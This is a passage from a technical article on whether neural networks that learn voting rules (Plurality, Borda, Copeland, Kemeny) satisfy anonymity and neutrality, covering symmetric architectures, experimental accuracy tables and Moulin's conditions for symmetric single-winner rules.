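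The network fails the neutrality test on 19.5% of profiles and gives a wrong answer on 4.6%. We therefore estimate that, on a typical failing profile, it is wrong for at most a quarter of the ways of naming the candidates. On at least 14.9% of all profiles, it is right with the original names but fails the test.

Those profiles best fit the phrase "right for the wrong reasons". The network picked the Plurality winner, but would not have if the candidates had been numbered differently. How much this matters depends on who assigns the numbers. If a lottery assigns them, the relevant figure is the chance that one random renaming changes the result, which is at most 9.2%. If an official who can run the network beforehand assigns them, the 19.5% failure rate is more relevant, because the official can try many numberings and keep a favourable one.

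### Near-ties as a possible cause

Close elections could explain why the errors cluster. When A leads B by one vote under Plurality, changing a single ballot can produce a tie or make B the winner, so the network must distinguish between almost identical inputs. In the averaging network, changing one of 77 ballots shifts the average by only 1/77 of the difference between the lists for the old and new rankings. If A leads by 20 votes, a rough estimate of the totals is enough to identify the winner.

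Renaming the candidates or reordering the voters doesn't change the margin, so every version of a close election is also close. If the network errs mainly on close elections, its errors will cluster among the versions of those elections, as the neutrality figures suggest.

A small bias is enough to produce this pattern. A network could count first places perfectly but always add half a vote to candidate 1's total. Half a vote can't lift her above a candidate who is a full vote ahead, so the network would err only when she ties for first place, by electing her alone instead of declaring a tie. But it would violate neutrality on every profile with a tie for first place. If candidates 4 and 6 tie, the network correctly elects both, but if candidate 4 is renamed candidate 1, it elects only her.

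With seven candidates, candidate 1 takes part in two-sevenths of all two-way ties. The violation rate is then 3.5 times the error rate, so an error rate of 4.6% would mean a violation rate of about 16%. The real network's ratio was 4.2 over elections of all sizes. The calculation shows that a network can come very close to counting votes correctly and still often fail the neutrality test, though it does not show that the real network had such a bias.

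Close elections are also common. Under Impartial Culture with two candidates, 12.5% of elections with 40 voters end in an exact tie, and 24% of elections with 41 voters have a margin of one vote. With more candidates, each gets fewer first places on average. Seven candidates sharing 40 first places average fewer than six each, so ties for the lead are frequent.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give two examples from a later experiment, in which the networks had no rule to imitate. In these examples, the leading candidates received probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, just on either side of the threshold for winning. The examples are not a random sample of the network's mistakes, because the researchers had searched for small profiles on which it disagreed with known rules.

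Hornischer and Terzopoulou found large neutrality losses under Mallows too, which seems to count against the explanation. Voters' rankings in Mallows profiles resemble one another, so there is often a clear favourite, and there should be fewer close elections and fewer violations. But they drew the degree of agreement at random, which mixes nearly unanimous electorates with divided ones, and a fixed reference ranking would create extra violations for the reason given above. Sorting the failed profiles by margin would settle the question, but the published rates combine all margins and numbers of candidates.

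If near-ties cause the violations, violations should be rare in elections with a clear winner. That would be only partly reassuring, because equal treatment matters most in close elections, where a slight bias in the count can change who wins.

### Surprisingly bad or surprisingly good?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou offer two readings of these results. The favourable one, mentioned earlier, rests on the 50 checks per profile. On the unfavourable one, the results look surprisingly bad if one expects an accurate network to have "gotten the idea" of the rule, including its equal treatment of voters and candidates. They don't choose between the two, but argue that either way, the network often fails to give the desired answer after a permutation.

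If the network had learned a neutral rule that differed from Plurality on 4.6% of profiles, it would have passed the neutrality test on every profile. If its errors had been independent of one another, it would have passed on about 48%. It actually passed on 80.5%, which is between the two.

However, a higher pass rate than the haphazard network's does not show that the network has partly learned neutrality. Any method that is reliable in clear elections and unreliable in close ones will have a higher pass rate, even if it always favours the same candidate when the result is close, like the network with the extra half-vote. The pass rate shows that the errors are not spread evenly over the profiles, but not why.

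Whether the results are surprisingly bad also depends on what one expects training to achieve. The loss function rewards picking the right winners on random profiles. It does not reward consistency between two versions of the same profile, and the network almost never sees two versions of a large profile during training. Once the network is nearly always right, its remaining errors have little effect on the loss, however unequal the treatment behind them.

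### Do the networks prefer anonymity to neutrality?

The plain and convolutional networks usually lost more on neutrality than on anonymity, and the difference was smallest for those trained on Plurality. The results do not support Hornischer and Terzopoulou's conclusion that the networks "take a stance" on a well-known tension between the two axioms and that this reveals an inherent bias.

The two axioms conflict only for rules that must always name exactly one winner. If one voter ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, naming both as winners respects both axioms, but naming just one violates at least one axiom. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and the networks can all declare ties, so a network that imitated its rule perfectly would satisfy both axioms everywhere.

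Anonymity and neutrality can conflict only after the network has already made a mistake. With two candidates, every exact tie has the same symmetry as the election with two voters, so a network that wrongly names one winner must violate one principle or the other. This follows from failing to declare the tie, so the argument doesn't apply to the many profiles on which the rule has a single winner.

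To show a real trade-off, a study would have to find that networks of similar accuracy lose neutrality when they gain anonymity. A higher loss on one axiom than on the other is not enough, because a network can do worse on one even if the two do not conflict.

The tests don't explain the difference between the losses, so another explanation is needed. If anything, the tests are stricter on anonymity. Five voters can already be ordered in 120 ways, so nearly all electorates allow many reorderings, while an election with two candidates allows only one renaming, which swaps them.

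The cause may be that there are many more voters than candidates. When a network adds up contributions from dozens of ballots, small differences between the voters' weights partly cancel out, so reordering the ballots has little effect. Renaming the candidates moves the decision to different output units, each with its own weights and small errors. There are at most seven of these units, so their errors cancel out much less. Nobody has tested this explanation, but unlike the idea of a stance, it doesn't require a conflict between axioms that the three rules satisfy together.

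### Would longer training remove the violations?

Since every violation of anonymity or neutrality involves an error, networks with fewer errors should violate these axioms less. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained small networks on a laptop, with about three million examples each. Anil and Bao's plain network had roughly 10 million weights, about 20 times as many, and was trained on 61 million examples (960,000 steps of 64 elections each). On elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, its accuracy for Plurality rounded to 100%.

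If this network's true error rate was below 0.5%, one random reordering of the voters would change its answer on less than 1% of profiles. The same bound does not follow for renaming the candidates, because these networks output exactly one winner and the rule must break ties. For 50 reorderings of the voters, the bound is about 25%, so even an accuracy that rounds to 100% does not guarantee a good result on the strict test, although the actual result could be much better than the bound.

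More training also helped less with other rules. The same kind of plain network reached 95% accuracy for Borda but only 81% for Copeland. Anil and Bao's three architectures that treat all voters alike reached 81% to 83% for Copeland, far from the nearly perfect imitation that Hornischer and Terzopoulou attribute to them. Violations may therefore be harder to remove from a network trained on Copeland.

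The same training method can produce quite different networks. The averaging network's 98.8% accuracy for Plurality, given earlier, is the average of ten training runs on different parts of one dataset, and single runs ranged from 95.8% to 99.9%. The bound of 51e limits neutrality failures to about 5% at 99.9% accuracy but gives no limit at 95.8%. The 19.5% failure rate comes from a single network with 95.4% accuracy, and another run could have produced a much lower rate.

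A different architecture may help too. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Pu (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on Plurality, Borda and Copeland. The transformer predicted the winners accurately and satisfied the axioms almost as often as the rules do, especially anonymity. But Pu's loss function includes the axioms, so this result does not show what a network learns from the winners alone.

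## What does it guarantee if the network treats all voters alike?

Some architectures, such as Hornischer and Terzopoulou's averaging network, guarantee anonymity for every setting of the weights, meaning that the output depends only on how many voters cast each ranking. This does not make the output accurate or even sensible. Because the guarantee holds before any training, it is also no evidence of what the network has learned.

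### Anonymity and the tally

The tally of a profile lists how many voters submitted each possible ranking. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so the tally of the 21-voter election has 24 entries: 3, 5, 7, 6 and twenty zeros. The table that introduced this election was a tally, since it did not show which voter cast which ballot.

A voting rule is anonymous exactly when it depends only on the tally. If voters exchange ballots, the tally stays the same, so a rule that depends only on the tally keeps the same winners. Conversely, suppose F is an anonymous rule and two profiles P and Q have the same tally. Every ranking occurs equally often in both, so some reordering π of the voters turns P into Q. Anonymity then gives F(Q) = F(π(P)) = F(P).

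Social choice theorists routinely use this fact, though they have several names for the tally. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) calls it a "voting situation", and Xia's *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) calls it a "histogram".

### Adding up codes

A network could compute the tally and choose the winners from it, but the tally is very long. Seven candidates allow 5,040 rankings, and 29 candidates about 8.8 × 10³⁰. Deep Sets, an architecture based on the transform-and-add method mentioned earlier, works with a shorter summary. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each ballot into a list of numbers, which we can call its code. The network adds up the codes, and a second part, the decoder, computes the winners from the sum. If Pᵢ is the ballot of voter i, c the encoder and g the decoder, then

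F(P) = g(c(P₁) + c(P₂) + … + c(Pₙ)).

Every function of this form is anonymous. The converse also holds: every anonymous rule has this form. To see why, give each ballot a code with one place for each possible ranking, and put a 1 in the place of the ranking it contains and 0s elsewhere. The sum of these codes is the tally, and an anonymous rule needs nothing else. (Whether a network of realistic size can represent a given rule is a separate question.)

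Familiar rules need much smaller codes. For the 21-voter election, with the numbers in the order A, B, C, D, they are as follows.

| Rule | Code of the ballot B, D, C, A | Sum over all 21 ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 6, 0 | A, with the largest total |
| Borda | 0, 3, 1, 2 | 24, 44, 38, 20 | B, with the largest total |
| Copeland | 12 numbers, one for each ordered pair of candidates: 1 if the voter prefers the first to the second, otherwise 0 | The table of pairwise counts | C, who wins the most contests |

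Maximin can use the same encoding as Copeland and needs only a different decoder. With seven candidates, Plurality and Borda need seven numbers per ballot, Copeland needs 42, and the full tally needs 5,040.

### Generalized scoring rules

The encoder and decoder resemble a construction from social choice theory. Xia and Conitzer's *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008) studies how often a group of voters can change a result by voting insincerely, and for that purpose it defines a class of rules that covers nearly all the usual ones. Under a generalized scoring rule, each ballot contributes a list of scores, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. The decoder may check whether the first total is larger than the third, for example, but not by how much.

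Plurality and Borda fit this definition directly, because they compare the candidates' totals. Copeland fits too, because each of its two-way contests compares two totals. Maximin also fits, and Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) note in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that Kemeny's rule does as well.

Mossel and his co-authors give an equivalent geometric description of generalized scoring rules. Each entry of the tally, divided by the number of voters, becomes one coordinate of a point. A generalized scoring rule uses finitely many flat boundaries to divide the space of these points into regions, and it elects the same candidate throughout each region. For Plurality, one boundary contains the points where A and B have equally many first places.

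*Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules* (Xia and Conitzer, 2009) proved that a single-winner rule is a generalized scoring rule exactly when it is anonymous and "finitely locally consistent". A rule is consistent if, whenever two electorates each elect candidate x, the combined electorate also elects x. Finite local consistency requires this only within each of finitely many groups of profiles. Copeland satisfies it if we group profiles by who beats whom. When two electorates agree on the result of every two-way contest, the combined electorate has the same results and therefore the same winner.

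This second condition excludes some anonymous rules. It implies that copying every ballot the same number of times cannot change the winner, but Xia and Conitzer point out that it can under Dodgson's rule.

It also excludes rules that nobody would propose. Mossel and colleagues give an example in which each ballot's code is the number of the candidate it ranks first. The rule adds these numbers, divides the sum by the number of candidates and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder. If A, B, C and D have the numbers 1 to 4 and a remainder of 0 stands for D, the 21 ballots add up to 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 40. The remainder is 0, so D wins. Yet nobody ranks D first, and every voter prefers B to D. If one of A's supporters now ranks B first instead, the sum rises to 41 and A wins. Any single voter can elect any candidate by choosing which candidate to rank first.

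This rule is anonymous and has the Deep Sets form, with a code of only one number. A Deep Sets network that computed it would pass every test of anonymity.

### Other architectures with the same symmetry

Deep Sets encodes each ballot separately and then adds up the codes. Anil and Bao also tried two architectures that let each ballot's code depend on the other ballots.

The Set Transformer uses attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. It replaces each ballot's code with a new one, computed partly from a weighted average over all the ballots. The weights depend on what the codes contain, not on their places in the list, so reordering the ballots only reorders the new codes. After several such layers, a final weighted average combines the ballots into a single summary that is the same whatever order they came in.

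The graph network treats the ballots as points, all connected to one another. In each layer, a ballot's new code depends on its old code and on the sum of the other ballots' codes. After the last layer, the network averages over the ballots. As in the Set Transformer, every layer is equivariant under permutations of the voters and the last step is invariant, so the whole network is anonymous.

The guarantee depends on the input as well as on the architecture. Anil and Bao mention that labelling each ballot with its voter would let the same networks treat voters differently, which might be useful for a recommender system with regular users. There is also a small exception in practice because computers round after each addition, so changing the order of the ballots can change the last digits of a sum and, very rarely, the winner of an almost exact tie.

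None of these architectures guarantees neutrality. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes them as theoretically suited to both anonymity and neutrality. But *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) correctly notes that invariance under permutations of the voters does not determine how a network treats the candidates.

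### Does the symmetry improve accuracy?

Anil and Bao ran the standard experiment on how well such networks imitate voting rules. They compared the three symmetric architectures with the plain network described earlier, giving each about 10 million weights. The elections again had up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, and each ballot was equally likely to be any ranking, as under Impartial Culture. They removed elections with tied winners, so the networks had to name only one candidate.

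Kemeny's rule was an exception because its winner is slow to compute. The elections for this rule had 3 to 10 candidates and still included ties, which the solver could not detect efficiently. The table gives the share of test elections in which each network predicted the rule's winner.

| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
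| Graph network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Deep Sets | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Plain network | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The symmetric networks were at least as accurate as the plain one on every rule, although the plain network trained for three times as many steps. The advantage was large only for Kemeny. For Copeland it was at most two percentage points, and all four networks were wrong on at least 17% of elections. On those elections, the symmetric networks chose the wrong winner whatever the order of the ballots.

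Symmetry also can't explain the whole advantage for Kemeny. All three symmetric networks are exactly anonymous, yet their accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. The 12-point gap between the graph network and the Set Transformer is twice the gap between the plain network and the graph network.

The comparison is less even than the equal number of weights suggests. The plain network has a separate input for every combination of voter, place and candidate, or 99 × 29 × 29 = 83,259 inputs. Connecting them to a first layer of 120 units uses nearly all of its 10 million weights. Deep Sets applies the same small encoder to every ballot, so its layers can have 1,065 units. Some of its advantage may come from these wider layers. That is still a benefit of sharing weights among the voters, but a larger plain network might have matched Deep Sets.

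The differences nearly disappeared when Anil and Bao tested the same networks on elections drawn from real preferences, using film ratings and rankings of sushi and puzzles. Every network, including the plain one, reached at least 96% for every rule. But those elections had only 3, 4 or 10 candidates, so their smaller size may account for much of the improvement. People's tastes also overlap, which tends to produce clearer winners than random ballots do.

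### What the transfer to larger elections shows

The plain network has inputs for at most 99 voters, but a symmetric network can process any number of ballots. Anil and Bao therefore tested the symmetric networks on elections with up to 199 voters, twice the largest number in training. The table compares the networks' accuracy on elections with 2 to 49 voters and with 150 to 199.

| Rule | Set Transformer | Graph network | Deep Sets |
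|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Borda | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Copeland | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
| Maximin | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Kemeny | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 0.91 → 0.87 |

Anil and Bao conclude from the results for Borda, and similar ones for the other rules, that the networks "have indeed learned proper set-input functions" instead of overfitting to the election sizes in the training data. A set-input function is one that is invariant to the order of its inputs. The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow, because these networks compute set-input functions with any weights, including their random initial ones. They would still have done so if their accuracy had collapsed at 199 voters. The graph network's accuracy for Kemeny did fall from 0.82 to 0.76, but the network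 remained exactly anonymous.

The second half has better support. The results show that the decoder can largely interpret sums beyond those that occur with fewer than 100 voters, though it could have learned to interpret only those. But the architecture may partly explain this too.

Suppose we copy every ballot in a 99-voter election to get one with 198 voters. If a network adds up the ballots' codes, the sum doubles and the decoder's output may change. If it averages them, the average and the output stay the same. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) states more generally that any rule depending only on the average code carries over exactly to larger sets with the same proportions. Plurality, Borda, Copeland, Maximin and Kemeny also elect the same winners after such copying, so an averaging network is exactly as accurate on the copied elections as on the originals,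 whatever its weights.

Most elections with 198 voters are not copies of smaller ones, but a related effect applies to random samples. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, fed increasingly large sets of random numbers to untrained networks. The outputs approached a fixed value in networks that averaged their codes, but not in networks that added the codes or took their maximum. An averaging network's output can therefore become steady as its input grows, even if the network hasn't learned anything.

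The Set Transformer also has this advantage. Its attention weights normally add up to 1, so copying every ballot leaves the weighted averages unchanged. Anil and Bao's graph network does not have it, because its layers add up the other ballots' codes and it averages only at the end. As one might expect, the graph network lost the most accuracy on Kemeny, but it lost less than the Set Transformer on Maximin, so the results show no clear effect of averaging.

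The unfamiliar sizes are probably not the main reason for the losses. The Set Transformer's accuracy for Maximin had already fallen from 0.83 with 2 to 49 voters to 0.77 with 50 to 99, all sizes it had seen in training. It then fell only to 0.74 with 150 to 199. One likely cause is that large random elections are closer relative to their size. When all rankings are equally likely, the typical margin grows with the square root of the number of voters. Four times as many voters double the margin in votes but halve it as a share of the electorate, so a network that works with averages must detect smaller differences. Anil and Bao did not test this explanation.

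### How many rules are anonymous?

With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so ten voters can produce 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 profiles. But there are only 3,003 ways to divide ten ballots among six rankings, so there are only 3,003 possible tallies. An anonymous rule must give the same result for all profiles with the same tally, which leaves about 20,000 times fewer cases to decide.

Treating all voters alike helps the network learn. Suppose the ten voters cast six different rankings, four of them chosen by two voters each and two by one voter each. These ballots can be arranged in 226,800 orders. A symmetric network trained on one order gives the same answer for all the others, while a plain network may have to learn many of them separately. An and Du likewise list sample efficiency among the practical gains of symmetric architectures.

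But anonymity does little to narrow down which rule the network computes. A single-winner rule can choose any of the three candidates for each of the 3,003 tallies, so there are 3³⁰⁰³ anonymous rules, a number with 1,433 digits. One of them always elects A, another elects the candidate with the fewest first places, and others give each tally a fixed winner that was picked at random.

Adding an obvious requirement barely reduces the number. Suppose a candidate whom all ten voters rank first must win. If all ten rank A first, they can still differ over the order of B and C, which gives 11 tallies. The three candidates together account for 33 tallies, and the rule can still choose any winner for the other 2,970.

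### Why a guaranteed axiom is no evidence of learning

Hornischer and Terzopoulou's averaging network satisfied anonymity on every profile, but it would have done so even with random weights. The result is therefore no evidence that training on Plurality, Borda or Copeland taught the network anything about equal treatment. An and Du describe such designs as "architectural axiom enforcement", which is more accurate than saying that the network learned the axiom.

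If a plain network imitated Borda well and passed a strict anonymity test, that would show it had learned to treat voters alike in training, because most settings of its weights treat voters differently. The plain networks' failures are also informative, because their architecture allowed them to succeed.

The guarantee is more valuable to voters than a good test result because it covers every profile, including untested ones, and prevents an official from changing the winner by rearranging the ballots. Voters have little reason to care whether this protection came from training or from the network's design, because the difference matters only for judging what the network learned.

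The guarantee also covers only part of using the right information. Plurality uses only the candidates' first-place totals. With ten voters and three candidates, there are 66 possible sets of these totals but 3,003 possible tallies of full rankings. An anonymous network trained on Plurality may still respond to any details of the tally that Plurality ignores.

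## Can the network also treat all candidates alike, and what happens to ties?

Several architectures can guarantee neutrality as well as anonymity. Such a network must give equal scores to candidates who are interchangeable in the ballots. If it must also name exactly one winner, it sometimes has to elect a candidate whom every voter ranks last.

Anil and Bao remark that their networks, which are anonymous by design, could be made neutral instead, but would then no longer be anonymous. Their networks take an election as a set of ballots. The neutral version would regroup the same numbers by candidate, so that its input is a set of candidates, each with a list of the places she gets from voter 1, voter 2 and so on. The result would then depend on the order of the voters but not on the order of the candidates.

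This trade-off comes from the regrouping, not from a conflict between the two symmetries. A profile is a grid with a row for each voter and a column for each candidate, where each cell holds the candidate's place in that voter's ranking. Reordering the voters permutes the rows, and renaming the candidates permutes the columns, so the network has to be invariant under row permutations and equivariant under column permutations. Borda's rule is both, because it converts every cell to points by the same formula, adds up each column and picks the largest total. None of these steps depends on the order of the rows or columns.

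### Sharing weights among the candidates

The network in *Objective Social Choice* generalises these steps. It is meant to find the best of several candidates, such as papers under review, from the rankings of people who know the candidates to different degrees. For each candidate on a ballot, the network receives the candidate's place, scaled from 1 for first to 0 for last, and a number for how often the voter has observed that candidate.

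Every layer treats all the candidates alike by subtracting the highest candidate's value from each candidate's value and applying the same weights to every result. Suppose the values for A, B, C and D are 24, 44, 38 and 20, their Borda totals in the 21-voter election. Subtracting the highest value gives −20, 0, −6 and −24. If A and B swap names, the highest value is still 44 and the first two results swap places, so the layer is equivariant. The final version of the network applies four such layers to each ballot, adds up the results across voters, applies two more layers and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

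No weight belongs to a particular voter or candidate, so the network can process elections of any size. It learned from at most 640,000 random elections with 5 to 350 voters and 5 to 15 candidates. In tests with 100 voters and ten candidates, the quality of its choice was on average 0.279 standard deviations below that of the best candidate, compared with 0.331 for Borda. However, Borda doesn't use the voters' experience. The network was trained to find the best option, so these results don't show how well it would imitate a voting rule.

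The network is also not anonymous in the usual sense, because it can give more weight to experienced voters. If two voters exchange only their ballots, the result may change, but it stays the same if they also exchange their records of experience. Without these records, the same architecture is anonymous and neutral by design.

### Elections as graphs

Li and colleagues represent an election as a graph in which each voter and each candidate is a point, and a line connects every voter to every candidate. If the voter ranks the candidate in place r out of m, the line is labeled with the number 1 − r/m. With ten candidates, first place gives 0.9 and last place gives 0. Each point is initially labeled only as a voter or a candidate.

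The network has four layers. Each layer updates every line using the line's old value and the points at its two ends. It also updates every point using the point's old value and the messages that arrive along its lines. All lines share one set of weights, and so do all points. After the last layer, the network discards the voters' outputs and converts the candidates' outputs into probabilities.

Both guarantees hold because permuting the points permutes the outputs in the same way. Reordering the voters permutes only the voters' outputs, which the network discards, so the result stays the same. Renaming the candidates permutes the candidates' outputs to match.

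The network in *Objective Social Choice* guaranteed neutrality and handled new numbers of candidates six years before Li and colleagues wrote that earlier methods could do neither. Their contribution is to test how well such a network imitates voting rules, and they also argue that it can approximate any voting rule.

They trained it on 100,000 random elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates, and tested it on larger ones. Besides four rules described earlier, they included the single transferable vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes her ballots on to the voters' next choices, and repeats this until one candidate has a majority. The table compares the share of correct winners for the graph network, their Deep Sets network, and the network that Anil and Bao trained.

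| Rule | Graph network, 15 candidates | Graph network, 20 candidates | Li and colleagues' Deep Sets, 10 candidates | Anil and Bao's Deep Sets, up to 29 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Borda | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Copeland | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Maximin | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.42 | – |

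The graph network kept nearly all its accuracy with twice as many candidates as in training. The Deep Sets networks cannot process the extra candidates because they have a fixed number of outputs.

The perfect score for Borda is the least surprising. The number on each line is the candidate's Borda points from that voter divided by m, so the network only has to add up each candidate's lines. The same encoding may explain the fall for Plurality. A first place among ten candidates and a second place among 20 both have the value 0.9, so a network that learned to recognise first places partly by their value would also count some second places. Li and colleagues did not test this.

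An accuracy of 0.49 for the single transferable vote is low, though random guessing among 20 candidates would give 0.05. The network did much better on real preferences. Its accuracy was at least 0.92 for every rule, and at least 0.94 for the single transferable vote, on samples of 50 voters and five candidates from a survey in Grenoble during the 2017 French presidential election. On 100 people's ratings of ten films, its accuracy was at least 0.87.

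### Is the comparison with Deep Sets fair?

Li and colleagues conclude that their network "substantially outperforms" Deep Sets. They suggest this is due to neutrality, since the network doesn't have to use any capacity to learn it. But their Deep Sets network was far from the best Deep Sets network, as the last column of the table shows. Anil and Bao used about ten times as many weights and 20 million elections instead of 100,000. Anil and Bao's Deep Sets network was more accurate than the graph network for Copeland and Maximin, although the elections differed in size and Anil and Bao had removed ties.

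When Li and colleagues gave Deep Sets the candidates' Borda points as input, it predicted the Borda winner in only 41% of elections. This suggests a failure in training rather than a limit of the architecture, because Deep Sets can represent Borda exactly in this case by adding up its inputs and passing on the totals. Their version also added the codes instead of averaging them, which may have lowered its accuracy because the test elections had more voters than any in training.

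The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that the graph network learns more from few examples. Neutrality probably helps, as anonymity does, because a neutral network doesn't have to learn the same election separately for each of the 3,628,800 ways to name ten candidates. But the two networks also process ballots differently, so a fairer test of neutrality would compare two graph networks, one of which had separate weights for each candidate.

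### Averaging over all the names

The third construction turns any network into a neutral one, even a network that treats the candidates very unequally. Hornischer and Terzopoulou take a profile, rename the candidates in every possible way and run the network on each version. They then translate each output back into the original names and average the results. If f(P) is the network's list of scores for the profile P, the new list is

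f̄(P) = (1/m!) × the sum of σ⁻¹(f(σ(P))) over all m! renamings σ.

Renaming the candidates beforehand only changes the order in which the network processes the same versions, so the average is the same apart from the new names.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of candidates. Five candidates require 120 runs of the network, seven require 5,040, and ten require more than 3.6 million. The 20 candidates that the graph network handles in one run would require about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

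Hornischer and Terzopoulou applied this method to their averaging network, which was already anonymous, so it became neutral as well. Their plain and convolutional networks would also have needed an average over all orders of the voters, and 55 voters can be ordered in 55! (about 10⁷³) ways. So they also tried a random sample of 12 renamings with ten orders each. A sample doesn't guarantee either symmetry, and the plain network still failed the neutrality test on about 13% of profiles.

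Sorting the ballots alphabetically before the network processes them achieves anonymity with less computation. Every order of the same ballots then produces the same input, so any network becomes anonymous. Averaging over the 120 renamings of the candidates, and sorting again after each one, adds neutrality.

Averaging might also correct errors. The network that failed the neutrality test on 19.5% of profiles was usually right under most ways of naming the candidates, so its correct outputs could outweigh the wrong ones. But the effect of averaging on imitation is unknown, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou used it only for networks that had no rule to imitate. Unlike shared weights, averaging after training cannot help a network learn from fewer examples.

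### Why interchangeable candidates must tie

Consider any network with both symmetries, and write s(x, P) for the score it gives candidate x in profile P. Suppose that a renaming σ turns x into y but leaves the tally unchanged. By neutrality, y's score in σ(P) equals x's score in P. By anonymity, every candidate has the same score in σ(P) as in P, because the two profiles have the same tally. Together these give

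s(y, P) = s(y, σ(P)) = s(x, P).

The two candidates have equal scores whatever the weights are, so no training can separate them.

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. If a symmetry of the records turns one contestant into another, only outside information, such as a coin toss or a list of names, can rank one above the other. A symmetric procedure can separate all contestants whom no such symmetry connects.

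Now suppose that five voters rank A, B, C and five rank B, A, C. Swapping the names of A and B turns each group's ballots into the other's, so the tally stays the same and A and B must have equal scores. A symmetric rule that must name one winner cannot choose A, because after the swap it would have to choose B from the same tally, and it cannot choose B for the same reason. It can only choose C, whom all ten voters rank last.

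With three candidates and ten voters, 63 of the 3,003 possible tallies have a swap of this kind. Swapping A and B pairs up the six rankings, and the two rankings in each pair must have equally many voters. There are 21 ways to divide five pairs of voters among the three pairs of rankings, and the same count holds for each of the three possible swaps, which gives 63. No tally is counted twice, because a tally with two different swaps would need equally many voters for all six rankings, and ten is not divisible by six.

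In 30 of these tallies, Plurality elects the candidate who takes no part in the swap, so there is no difficulty. In the other 33, the two interchangeable candidates tie for the lead. Plurality has ties on 333 tallies in total, and in the remaining 300 the tied candidates are not interchangeable. A symmetric rule can break those ties by using more of the information on the ballots, and counting second places settles 282 of them.

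Ties that symmetry makes unavoidable are therefore much rarer than ties under a particular rule, and they become rarer as the number of voters grows. If all rankings are equally likely, 5.8% of profiles with ten voters and three candidates allow a swap, compared with about 0.8% with 40 voters. Under plurality, about 10% of profiles with 40 voters still have a tie for the lead.

### When can a symmetric rule always name one winner?

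The economist Hervé Moulin determined which numbers of voters and candidates cause this conflict. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) states that an anonymous and neutral single-winner rule for n voters and m candidates exists unless m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. Majority rule works for three voters and two candidates, because the only such divisor of 3 is 3 itself. No such rule exists for ten voters and four candidates, because 2 divides 10 and 2 + 2 = 4. For example, if five voters rank A, B, C, D and five rank B, A, D, C, then swapping A with B and C with D leaves the tally unchanged. The rule must therefore treat A the same as B and C the same as D, so it cannot choose a single winner.

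*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves the condition by grouping candidates who can be renamed as one another without changing the tally. Suppose g renamings leave the tally unchanged, including the trivial one that changes no name. Every renaming except the trivial one changes every complete ranking, so the ballots fall into sets of g different rankings with equally many voters each, and g divides n. By a standard fact about symmetries, the size of each group of candidates divides g and so divides n. The group sizes add up to m, so if every group has at least two members, m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. If m is not such a sum, every tally has at least one candidate who is alone in her group, and a symmetric rule can elect her.

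That candidate may be a terrible choice, as C was in the election with ten voters. Moulin therefore has a second, stricter condition for rules that also satisfy the Pareto principle. Such a rule exists only if no whole number from 2 to m divides n. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) also discusses this condition.

| Voters | Candidates | Can a symmetric rule always name one winner? | Can it also satisfy the Pareto principle? |
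|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | No | No |
| 10 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 4 | No | No |
| 11 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 21 | 4 | Yes | No |

Campbell and Kelly (2015) show in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* that whenever there are more candidates than the smallest prime that divides the number of voters, every symmetric single-winner rule sometimes elects someone whom all voters rank near the bottom. With an even number of voters, that prime is 2, so three candidates are enough.

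A rule that always elects a single winner cannot be both anonymous and neutral if it must work for every number of voters, because two voters who disagree about two candidates create a tie that can't be broken without favoring a voter or a candidate. Hornischer and Terzopoulou state this without the condition on the number of voters, which is too strong for elections of a fixed size. With three voters and two candidates, for example, majority rule always elects one winner and is both anonymous and neutral. Their networks still face the conflict, since they must work for every number of voters up to a maximum.

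Incomplete ballots make the conflict worse. In the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, voters could rank up to five candidates, and Xia proves that the conflict arises under such a format for every sufficiently large number of voters. With 11 voters and five candidates, for example, a symmetric rule can always pick a sensible winner if every voter ranks all the candidates. But suppose each voter may list only one candidate, and A and B get four ballots each while C, D and E get one each. Swapping A with B and rotating C, D and E moves every candidate but leaves the tally unchanged, so no symmetric rule can pick a single winner.

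### What ties do to the training examples

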